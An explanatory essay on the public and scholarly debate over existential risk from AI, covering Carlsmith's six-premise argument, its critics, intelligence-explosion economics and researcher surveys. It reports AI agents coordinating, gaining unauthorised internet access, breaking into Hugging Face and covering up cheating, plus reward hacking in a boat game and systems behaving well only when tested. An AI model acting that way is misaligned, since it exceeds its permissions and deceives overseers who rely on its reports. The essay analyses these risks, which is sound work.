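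The disagreement became public in the summer of 2017. Musk told American state governors that AI could be a "fundamental risk to the existence of civilization", and that people would not know how to react until they saw robots going down the street killing people. Zuckerberg responded in a video broadcast. The Los Angeles Times article *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence* quotes him as saying that he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and that he found it "pretty irresponsible". He said that anyone who argued against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnoses for the sick. Musk wrote on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that "his understanding of the subject is limited".

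Musk wanted governments to act before the harm occurred. He told the governors to set up a regulatory agency that would first find out what companies were doing and then write rules. In the broadcast, Zuckerberg did not ask governments to do anything. He objected to slowing the work down and thought that the people who build a technology should be careful how they build it. The two men were partly talking about different kinds of AI. A program that spots tumours in scans can save lives whether or not a superintelligence would be dangerous, and an agency that only collected information would not have kept that program from patients. Zuckerberg's point has more force against rules that slow down all AI research, because some patients would die waiting for a better diagnosis.

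When Metz asked Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, about the quarrel in 2018, Hassabis said both men's views were extreme. He wanted to use the quiet years to prepare for when things got serious. Many researchers thought even preparation was premature. At a conference in Palm Springs that March, Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called worry about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. But OpenAI already had a small, harmless example of the badly worded wish. It had trained a program to win as many points as it could in a boat-racing video game, and the program did so by spinning in circles and ramming other boats. When Zuckerberg testified before Congress in April 2018, he conceded that many AI systems made decisions in ways that people didn't really understand.

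### From the pause letter to Bletchley Park

After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, a dispute that had mostly involved specialists and billionaires became front-page news. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit to which Musk had given $10 million in 2015, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause quickly. More than 1,000 people signed within days, including Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and no major laboratory announced a pause.

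In May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the danger. He, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the work on neural networks that underlies today's AI. His departure counted for more than another signature because he had spent decades building the field and gave up his job to speak out. The same month, Altman told Congress that AI urgently needed regulation. Days later, he and two colleagues wrote that superintelligence might be achievable within ten years, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023).

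On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Gates signed it. The pause letter had asked the laboratories to make a sacrifice, but this statement didn't mention any action or how large the risk was. Its brevity made agreement easier, and company heads could sign it and continue training larger models. It still showed that the leaders of the three most prominent laboratories took extinction seriously enough to say so publicly.

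A week later, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, published the most combative reply, an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error, because AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it has no desires. He divided the people who warned of danger into "Baptists", who believed in it, and "bootleggers", who stood to profit from restrictions. The names came from the two groups said to have supported the American ban on alcohol. He wanted governments to let large companies and start-ups build AI as fast as they could, leave open-source projects alone and keep the United States ahead of China. His argument counters the comparison of AI to a demon, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's outcome pump, which was dangerous without having desires.

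The two sides met in Toronto on 22 June at the Munk Debate, a public event at which the audience votes before and after. Bengio and Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, defended the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it. Support for the motion fell from 67% of the audience before the debate to 64% after it, while opposition rose from 33% to 36%. Under the rules, LeCun and Mitchell won because they had gained 3 percentage points, although most of the audience still agreed with the motion. The shift was small, and people who buy tickets to such a debate are not a representative sample of the public.

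In September, more than 20 leaders from technology companies and civil society met privately with US senators. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI. This was easy to agree to because he did not name a specific rule. Edgerton, citing one unnamed attendee, reported that Musk told the senators to stop worrying about self-driving cars and think about data centres so large that they would be visible from space.

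The British government held its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI might cause "catastrophic harm". Bloomberg's *AI doomers take center stage at the UK's AI Summit* describes delegates arguing over whether to prioritise extinction or present harms such as discrimination and misinformation. Aidan Gomez, who ran the AI company Cohere, said beforehand that he hoped "Terminator" scenarios would not dominate. In a closed session, participants discussed whether to pause development of the next models. By the evening, Tegmark thought the quarrel was "starting to melt away", because people who feared loss of control had realised they needed the others as allies to get any safety standards. Matt Clifford, who helped organise the summit, said it was about next year's models and that people often exaggerated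 the distinction between short-term and long-term risk.

### Did companies use fear to win favourable rules?

Just before the summit, Ng told the Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were lying about some of AI's risks to bring about strict regulation and shut out competitors. LeCun accused rivals, including Hassabis, of attempting "regulatory capture", which means getting a regulator to serve the industry it is supposed to restrain. But in a post that VentureBeat quoted, LeCun wrote that he had not used the word "lying" and that some of these leaders were genuinely worried, but wrong. Hassabis told Bloomberg that the criticism was preposterous. Hinton replied to Ng on X that his own departure from Google did not fit the theory, since he had left to talk about the threat.

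This mechanism does operate in other industries. If a licence to train a large model required $10 million of audits and legal work, Google could easily afford it, but a start-up might have to close. Rules that made developers responsible for every later use of their models would be even worse for anyone who publishes models for free download, as Meta (Facebook's parent company) did. LeCun's employer therefore had its own interest in opposing such rules, as did Andreessen's firm.

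Musk and Altman warned of extinction before OpenAI existed, and in their emails from 2015 and 2016 they wrote to each other in much the same terms as they used in public. If company heads had invented or inflated the danger, one would expect them to doubt it in private, to have begun talking about it once they had something to protect, and to support strict rules when legislators proposed them. The emails are evidence against the first two. But much of Musk and Altman's private worry was that Google would win, and in such emails it is hard to separate fear of the technology from fear of a competitor.

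The heads of the largest companies also mostly played down the danger. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving. According to *Genius Makers*, a 2021 history of the field, Zuckerberg made his 2014 dinner invitation partly because he did not want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would harm the world.

Companies' lobbying is better evidence of their motives than their speeches. OpenAI's proposals of May 2023 would have exempted models below a high capability threshold from licences and audits, putting most of the burden on OpenAI and its largest rivals. But Time reported in June that the company had also lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI law. In 2024, Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models, while Musk supported it.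 Companies that wanted heavy regulation to protect their position would have been more likely to welcome the bill. Their conduct fits a milder charge, that they call for regulation in general and then resist each particular rule. Ng's case would be considerably stronger if internal documents showed that a company had drafted a rule to hurt smaller rivals.

Hinton's reply shows that a person can believe in the danger without a company paying him to, and Bengio, a university professor, is another example. Companies may still have found their belief convenient, which is what Andreessen meant by Baptists and bootleggers. But even proof of bad motives would not establish whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. Tobacco companies had selfish reasons for denying that smoking causes cancer, but doctors refuted them by studying smokers.

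### Why people who feared the technology built it

Altman called superhuman AI the greatest threat to humanity and co-founded OpenAI within the year. Amodei, who had read drafts of Altman's warning, founded Anthropic in 2021 with several former OpenAI colleagues. Musk registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023, about two weeks before the publication of the pause letter he signed. The six-month pause would have suited xAI, which had not yet trained a model, and critics who accuse OpenAI of seeking regulatory capture could make a similar complaint about Musk.

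Most of the reasons they gave depend on the premise in Altman's email that somebody will build the technology regardless. If so, careful people who stay out leave the work to careless ones. According to Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, Musk said in July 2023 that AGI was inevitable and that spectators do not get to decide the outcome. He also did not want a "unipolar" future in which one company monopolises AI. Anthropic gave a scientific reason in *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023. Some dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to such models to study them. The company acknowledged that building them might speed up the race.

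Acting on this premise partly makes it true, because each careful newcomer hires researchers, raises money and gives the others a reason to hurry, so the technology arrives sooner. Entering the race is worthwhile only if the newcomer improves safety enough to outweigh the lost time for safety work, and nobody has found a convincing way to measure either. Musk seems to have concluded that his own entry did more harm than good. He told investors in March 2023, "I fear I may have done some things to accelerate it," Mollman reported. In July 2026 he told The Economist that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had sped up the race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). The judge in his lawsuit found it "ironic" that a man who warned of extinction was creating a company in the same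 field.

Musk also justified xAI by saying that its AI would have a safer character. He said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He argued that a superintelligence that wanted to understand the universe would keep people around because it would find humanity much more interesting than its absence. In his view, all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together are probably less interesting than people.

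Musk's proposal would at least replace the demand for obedience with a claim about what the machine wants, which Bensinger's argument suggests is the right thing to ask about. But a machine could find people interesting without being kind to them. Biologists find mice fascinating, and they infect them with diseases to learn more. A curious machine might need only a few thousand people, or might learn more by putting them in situations they would hate. Curiosity is also an open-ended goal, since there is always more to find out, and Omohundro's argument is strongest for goals of that kind. Musk's proposal also leaves freedom and comfort, which people care about, out of the machine's goal. This creates a Midas problem, because a "maximally" curious machine could sacrifice both to learn more.

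## The case for and against existential danger, set out in premises

Musk's claim that a curious machine would keep people around and Andreessen's claim that code has no desires each concern only one step in a longer argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out that argument as six premises and gives each a probability, so that a critic can say which probability is wrong and by how much. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, worked at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that funds research on the dangers of AI. He acknowledged that he and the people he discussed the subject with most were far more worried about it than average.

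### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They model the world accurately enough to predict what they would gain from having power over people. Such systems need not be superintelligent, because they could excel at a few of these tasks and be poor at everything else.

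Each premise in the table assumes the ones above it are true. The last column gives the final result if that premise were certain and the other five kept Carlsmith's figures.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far | Final result if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
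| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| Harmful power-seeking: some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
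| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

In the premise about alignment difficulty, a system counts as safe if it avoids seeking power in the situations it actually meets, given its abilities and any limits people put on it, even if it does not share every human value. Carlsmith expected complete safety to be very hard to achieve, because developers select systems by how they behave and do not directly control or understand the systems' objectives. But he thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary tests would expose many problems in advance. A dangerous system could still look attractive if it hid its aims, if its makers overestimated their control, or if a careless company wanted the profits anyway.

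A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to come first. He gave the premise about harmful power-seeking a 35% chance of being false, largely because he hoped people would respond to those accidents. He gave the last premise a 5% chance of being false because the machines might conceivably create a good future without us.

The product of the six figures is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that do not fit the premises exactly. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the separate steps.

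Halving the probability of any premise halves the result, but some premises can raise it more than others. Someone who is certain that alignment will be difficult, and otherwise agrees with Carlsmith, arrives at 12.8%, while certainty about the last premise hardly changes the result. When Carlsmith used his lowest and highest plausible figures for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The 5% is therefore a poor forecast, and he did not present it as a good one. The breakdown is more useful for finding where people disagree.

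### Does multiplying the steps hide the danger?

Yudkowsky thinks such calculations invite a mistake he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is from August 2015, when the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. At 50% for each stage, Trump's chance came to about 2%, but he won. If Trump survived the first four stages, he would be a much stronger candidate than Silver had assumed, so his chance of surviving the fifth should have been well above 50%.

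People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and they are reluctant to call any single step 98% likely, so the total depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, but twelve steps at 80% give 7%, even if the twelve describe the same chain of events. The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For example, a company might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive.

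Carlsmith listed these objections himself. In an appendix, he cut the argument to three premises, assigned them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions. In the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replied that people who refuse to break a claim into parts can overlook how many things it requires. One unconvinced commenter pointed out that a 5% chance of disaster means 95% confidence that there will be none, which seemed very high.

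Eli, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, suspects that the direction of the breakdown biases the answer. Carlsmith asks what must happen for catastrophe to occur, but one can also ask what must happen for people to become safe. For example, safety might require researchers to find a reliable method of alignment, every frontier developer to use it, the method to keep working as systems improve, and governments to catch anyone who skips it. If we give each condition an invented probability of 80%, the chance of safety is 41% and the chance of danger is 59%. Both calculations multiply moderate probabilities, and anyone who finds both plausible has contradicted themselves somewhere. Calculating in both directions is an easy way to check for this.

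### Yudkowsky and Soares: everyone dies

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make a much stronger claim. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, every person on Earth will die. They think governments can still prevent this by agreeing to stop development, and they wrote the book to persuade them to do so.

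Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that nobody writes down a modern AI's goals. Training adjusts the model until its outputs score well, and engineers cannot inspect the model to find out what aims result. They compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who left more offspring but produced people who enjoy sweetness and sex, and who invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. They likewise expect a trained AI to have a complicated set of strange preferences that match its makers' wishes only under training conditions. Very few such preferences are best satisfied by a world full of free and healthy people, who also use resources that the system could use for something else. In their view, a superintelligence would win any conflict with people, who would get no second attempt because every safety method would have been tested only on systems too weak to kill everyone.

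In Carlsmith's terms, Yudkowsky and Soares treat every step from alignment difficulty onward as nearly certain once the system is superintelligent. To be 95% confident that four separate steps will all hold, a person needs to average about 98.7% confidence in each. That would be extraordinarily high for independent events, but Yudkowsky and Soares think the steps are linked, because a large enough gap in ability would defeat the tests, the safeguards and the attempts at recovery all at once.

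The comparison with evolution is weaker than the rest. Nobody was overseeing evolution who could notice that humans were using contraceptives and adjust the process. Carlsmith makes a similar point about chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans. They did nothing to steer human evolution, while people control much of the process that produces AI. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that people control only the behaviour they can observe. That is a real limit, but it supports high uncertainty about a system's aims more than near-certainty that they are fatal.

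Readers also often ask how a superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people cannot predict the moves of a much better player, just as the Aztecs could not have guessed what Spanish ships carried. *AI Doomer Doublethink*, a hostile account by the blogger internetofbugs, calls this an argument from ignorance. The complaint is only partly fair. A chess beginner can be sure of losing to a champion without knowing how, but that confidence rests on a long record of champions beating beginners, and there is no such record of superintelligences fighting civilisations.

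### Can anyone build such systems?

LeCun disputes the feasibility premise. He has argued for years that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, partly because they learn from text and so gain little understanding of the physical world. He has also argued that their errors accumulate, because they write one word or word fragment at a time. If each has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the probability that an answer of *n* words stays on course is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, a 500-word answer would stay on course less than 1% of the time.

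The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. But a system that can run its code, check a proof or reread its own work can correct its mistakes. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be practically impossible under LeCun's formula with any realistic error rate. He could fairly reply that Lean, which is not a language model, did the checking. But Carlsmith's premise is about whole systems, and a system is just as dangerous whichever component catches its errors. The premise also doesn't require a machine that can drive or clear a table. LeCun may be right that language models will never have a child's grasp of the physical world, but they could still be dangerous without it.

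Pinker doubts the premise for another reason. In an open letter, he argued that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals through clever people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and much knowledge comes only from observation and experiment. Scott Alexander, who wrote the *Slate Star Codex* essay on OpenAI, replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, and that at some point a successor will exceed people. Pinker is right about experiments, and the need for them limits how quickly an AI could, say, develop a new drug. It limits hacking and persuasion much less, because a machine can try something and see the result in seconds.

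After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" (*The Doomers Feel Undeterred*). His colleague Sriram Krishnan said the idea of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". Evidence from about a year later counts against their view. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023. AI companies are also spending a larger share of American national income than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, which leaves little doubt about the incentives premise.

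If feasibility and incentives both rise to 100%, Carlsmith's total becomes 9.9%. He was hopeful about alignment partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress, but given the early arrival, researchers may have had only about five. Raising alignment difficulty from 40% to 60% for that reason would bring the total to about 15%.

### Would the machines seek power?

LeCun's better-known argument, made with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), is that intelligence alone does not produce a drive to dominate. They argued that evolution gave social animals this drive because it helped them survive and breed, and that nobody needs to build it into a machine. If they are right, machines are much less likely to be hard to align or to seek power in harmful ways.

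Their argument works well against the demon in Musk's 2014 speech, but not against the resource-seeking argument, because a system could seek power as a means to almost any goal without any wish to dominate. Whether real systems do so is a separate question. In 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, which organized its claims around Carlsmith's premises, called the evidence concerning but inconclusive. Experiments had produced many systems that exploited badly specified goals, but there was no public example of one seeking power against its makers' intentions.

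Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, criticised the resource-seeking argument in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology", published on 26 January 2026. He objected to its hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Anthropic's researchers had found models psychologically messier than that, with a wide range of human-like motives and characters absorbed from the writing they learn from. Later training seems to select among these characters more than it gives the model a new goal. A character with many ordinary motives might well stop short of seizing the world's resources, as most people would. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found the essay's remedies more interesting than its warnings.

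Amodei's observation weakens both the paper-clip scenario and LeCun's argument. If models acquire motives from human writing, they may also acquire ambition, resentment and fear of death from it, even though they never evolved. Amodei himself still worried that a model might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction or carry a moral idea to a murderous extreme.

Some readers accused Amodei of attacking a straw man. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a long response to his essay, rejected the accusation. Yudkowsky's outcome pump does push one quantity as far as it will go, so Amodei did not invent the assumption. But the argument in *If Anyone Builds It* assumes a system with a tangle of preferences, and a system with twenty goals has as much use for money and computing power as a system with one. Many goals would protect people only if some restrained the others,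 for example if the system also cared about honesty and about letting people correct it. Anthropic tries to train for this, but nobody can yet verify that it has succeeded, since a system that imitated these goals well would pass the same tests.

The gap that the 2023 review identified has since narrowed. In July 2026, as Chan and colleagues recount, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were taking security tests coordinated with one another, gained internet access without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay, sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but accepts that they violated instructions and covered up cheating. Carlsmith's premises require only that systems gain access they should not have because it serves an objective, which these agents did, whether or not they had volition in any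 deep sense. But their objective was connected with a test, and nothing suggests that they wanted lasting power over anyone. The episode makes harmful power-seeking more plausible than it was in 2023 and counts against LeCun's confidence that machines without a drive to dominate will stay within the limits people set.

### Would people keep control?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, mainly dispute the harmful power-seeking and disempowerment premises. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products from it and getting people to adopt them. Adoption depends on how quickly organisations, laws and habits change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread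 in a similar way, particularly in hospitals, power grids and other places where mistakes can be deadly.

They also argue that people can control a system without making its aims perfect. Engineers can limit its permissions, monitor it, keep it away from critical equipment and add the equivalent of circuit breakers. In their view, a system will have to prove itself on less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, so the scenario in which a clever, scheming system receives enormous power without a track record does not match how businesses buy software. If their case lowered the probability of disempowerment from 40% to 4%, Carlsmith's total would fall to about 1%, even if feasibility and incentives were treated as certain.

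However, the companies that make AI adopt it faster than anyone else. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The Hugging Face agents were also running inside a company's own testing programme, so slow adoption in hospitals offered no protection against them. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this was a failure of ordinary security, which better isolation would have prevented, and that the damage was far less than a trillion dollars. Events in 2026 have therefore weakened their argument about speed more than their argument about control. Their claim that a track record earns trust seems less convincing for systems that can recognise a test, since good behaviour under observation is then less reliable evidence of how they will behave later.

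A popular argument related to their view holds that people will have many chances to intervene before anything irreversible happens. Torben Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from checkpoints for intervention in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), where they reconstruct it as one of three dismissals that are common in the media but that philosophers had seldom examined carefully. The argument is appealing because if people have ten chances to stop a dangerous project and a 50% chance of using each, the probability that they miss all ten is about 1 in 1,000.

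That figure assumes that the failures are independent, which is Silver's mistake about Trump in reverse. One cause can disable every checkpoint. A company that ignores the first warning because its rival is three months behind will have the same reason to ignore the second, and a system that deceives one set of testers may deceive the next. A checkpoint also helps only if someone recognises it at the time and has the authority to act. Carlsmith's figures already include considerable optimism about warnings, so subtracting more for checkpoints risks counting them twice. Checkpoints do give people a reason to prefer slow progress, because ten warnings over ten years are more useful than ten in a month.

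### How fast could AI improve itself?

Carlsmith deliberately put less weight on recursive self-improvement than earlier writers had, and his argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. But an explosion would make the disempowerment premise considerably more likely, because people would have little time after a warning to stop the system before they no longer could.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, wrote the most thorough attack on the idea in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. By one well-known estimate, doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Large increases in computing power have also often produced only modest gains in performance. A process with several parts is also limited by its slowest part.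 Suppose AI does 90% of a research project 100 times faster, while the other 10% takes as long as before. The whole project then runs only about nine times faster, and even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than ten times faster.

Chan and colleagues, including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published the most prominent answer in September 2026. Employees of rival companies rarely co-sign a paper about a danger their own work could cause. The paper argues that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less through better software alone, without new chip factories. This is Good's loop, with AI systems as a larger and faster research workforce. Once systems reach expert level at today's running costs, a single company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands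 it employs now.

Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on a quantity called the returns to research effort, *r*. Roughly, *r* is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so doubling the software's efficiency doubles the workforce. Each doubling of total effort requires twice as much new work as the last one. If *r* is 1, the workforce has also doubled, so the next doubling of effort takes the same time. If *r* is 2, the workforce has quadrupled, so it takes half the time. If *r* is 0.5, the workforce is only about 1.4 times as large, so it takes about 1.4 times as long. In general, each doubling of effort takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1.

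The best available estimates put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. This addresses Thorstad's point that ideas get harder to find, because *r* already accounts for that, but it does not address his point about bottlenecks.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed or indirect, and the estimates of *r* rest on limited data and simplified models. If experiments need more computing power as models grow, a software-driven explosion may be impossible, and nobody outside the companies has the data to tell. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, though systems can generate their own practice material in mathematics and coding. Chan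 and colleagues have no data on which research tasks will resist automation. Training a leading model can take three months or more, however capable its designers are. They draw on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) to conclude that productivity gains from AI had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but were probably approaching it.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord shows why the training time matters so much. With *r* at 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so on paper infinitely many fit into a finite period. Ord points out that this is possible only if the time to produce each new generation shrinks rapidly toward zero. As long as a new model takes even a few weeks to train and test, progress cannot become infinite in a finite time. It could still grow faster than exponentially, which might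 be too fast for a parliament to respond in time.

Results from 2026 have weakened Thorstad's case but not refuted it. Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work by August with only high-level human supervision, up from about 1% early in the year. But Anthropic was measuring its own product, and automating more work does not necessarily speed up progress proportionally. GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers could solve. Even so, a process that Thorstad could reasonably treat as speculative in 2024 is now partly under way. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that leading developers believed machines had begun to accelerate their own evolution. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected gradual and manageable progress, said in September that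 he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

### Distraction and human frailty

Some critics dispute none of the six premises but object to the discussion itself. Hanna and Bender, in *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction*, an opinion article for Scientific American, wanted research and policy to focus on people using AI to hurt other people now. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, renewed the argument in The Intercept on 14 September, days after Altman, Amodei and Musk had called for slower development. She thinks guessing whether the executives believe what they say is a waste of time. In her view, talk of extinction conveniently lets them avoid harms that are already known, and she found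 the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* adds that the industry has set the terms of the debate, so interviewers treat its insiders as authorities and its critics as professional sceptics.

The distraction argument is the first of the three dismissals that Swoboda and colleagues examine. It doesn't refute the danger, because a warning can be both convenient and correct. As an argument about priorities, it depends on the factual claim that attention to one risk takes attention from others. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in three survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. People who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe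 but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The study measured opinion, though, and Lennard is writing about power. Legislatures have limited time, and ministers who spend it on extinction may well postpone a bill on data centres.

The distraction argument has also lost some of its natural supporters. On the day Lennard's article appeared, the left-wing magazine The Nation published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), which called for fear and aggressive regulation in response to reports of the technology's destructive power. The two articles differ less in their practical demands than their headlines suggest. A government that can inspect what companies do inside their data centres can better deal with both pollution and runaway agents.

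The remaining dismissal, the argument from human frailty, holds that AI poses no existential danger of its own and that the real threat is people, who are greedy, careless and too ready to trust machines. People do have these failings, but Carlsmith's argument already relies on them. Without rivalry and wishful thinking, hardly anyone would deploy a system that might seek power, and the premise of harmful power-seeking would fail. Carlsmith's calculation leaves out deliberate misuse, so people who fear human malice more than disobedient machines have a reason to put the total danger above his figure.

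## What surveys and forecasts show about the disagreement

Carlsmith, a philosopher, gave his 5% estimate for one kind of danger. AI researchers call such a figure a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as extinction. Since 2016, survey organisers have collected thousands of these figures from people who publish on AI, ranging from 0% to 100%.

### The AI Impacts surveys

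AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run four surveys of AI researchers. For the October 2023 survey, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded. As Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents were randomly given one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

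| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The questions did not separate disempowerment from extinction, so a respondent who answered 5% was not necessarily giving a 5% chance that everyone dies.

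The mean answer to the general question was 16.2%, about three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. In the same survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

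AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that the group sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. At the other end, a quarter put the risk at 1% or less, according to the quartiles that Hanania prints in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

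The mean, which rose by about two percentage points, is a better measure of the change in opinion than the doubled median. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and about 47% of respondents had already given at least 10% in 2023. Once that share passed half, the median jumped from one popular round number to the next. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published. Respondents gave them before AI systems reached gold-medal standard on the Mathematical Olympiad problems and before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

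Concern about extinction did not lead to agreement on how fast AI should progress. In 2024, AI Impacts asked which global pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. In a newer survey, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most capable AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Opinion may well have shifted since 2024, but the questions in the two surveys were different, and someone who would be more optimistic if AI progressed more slowly may still oppose making companies slow down.

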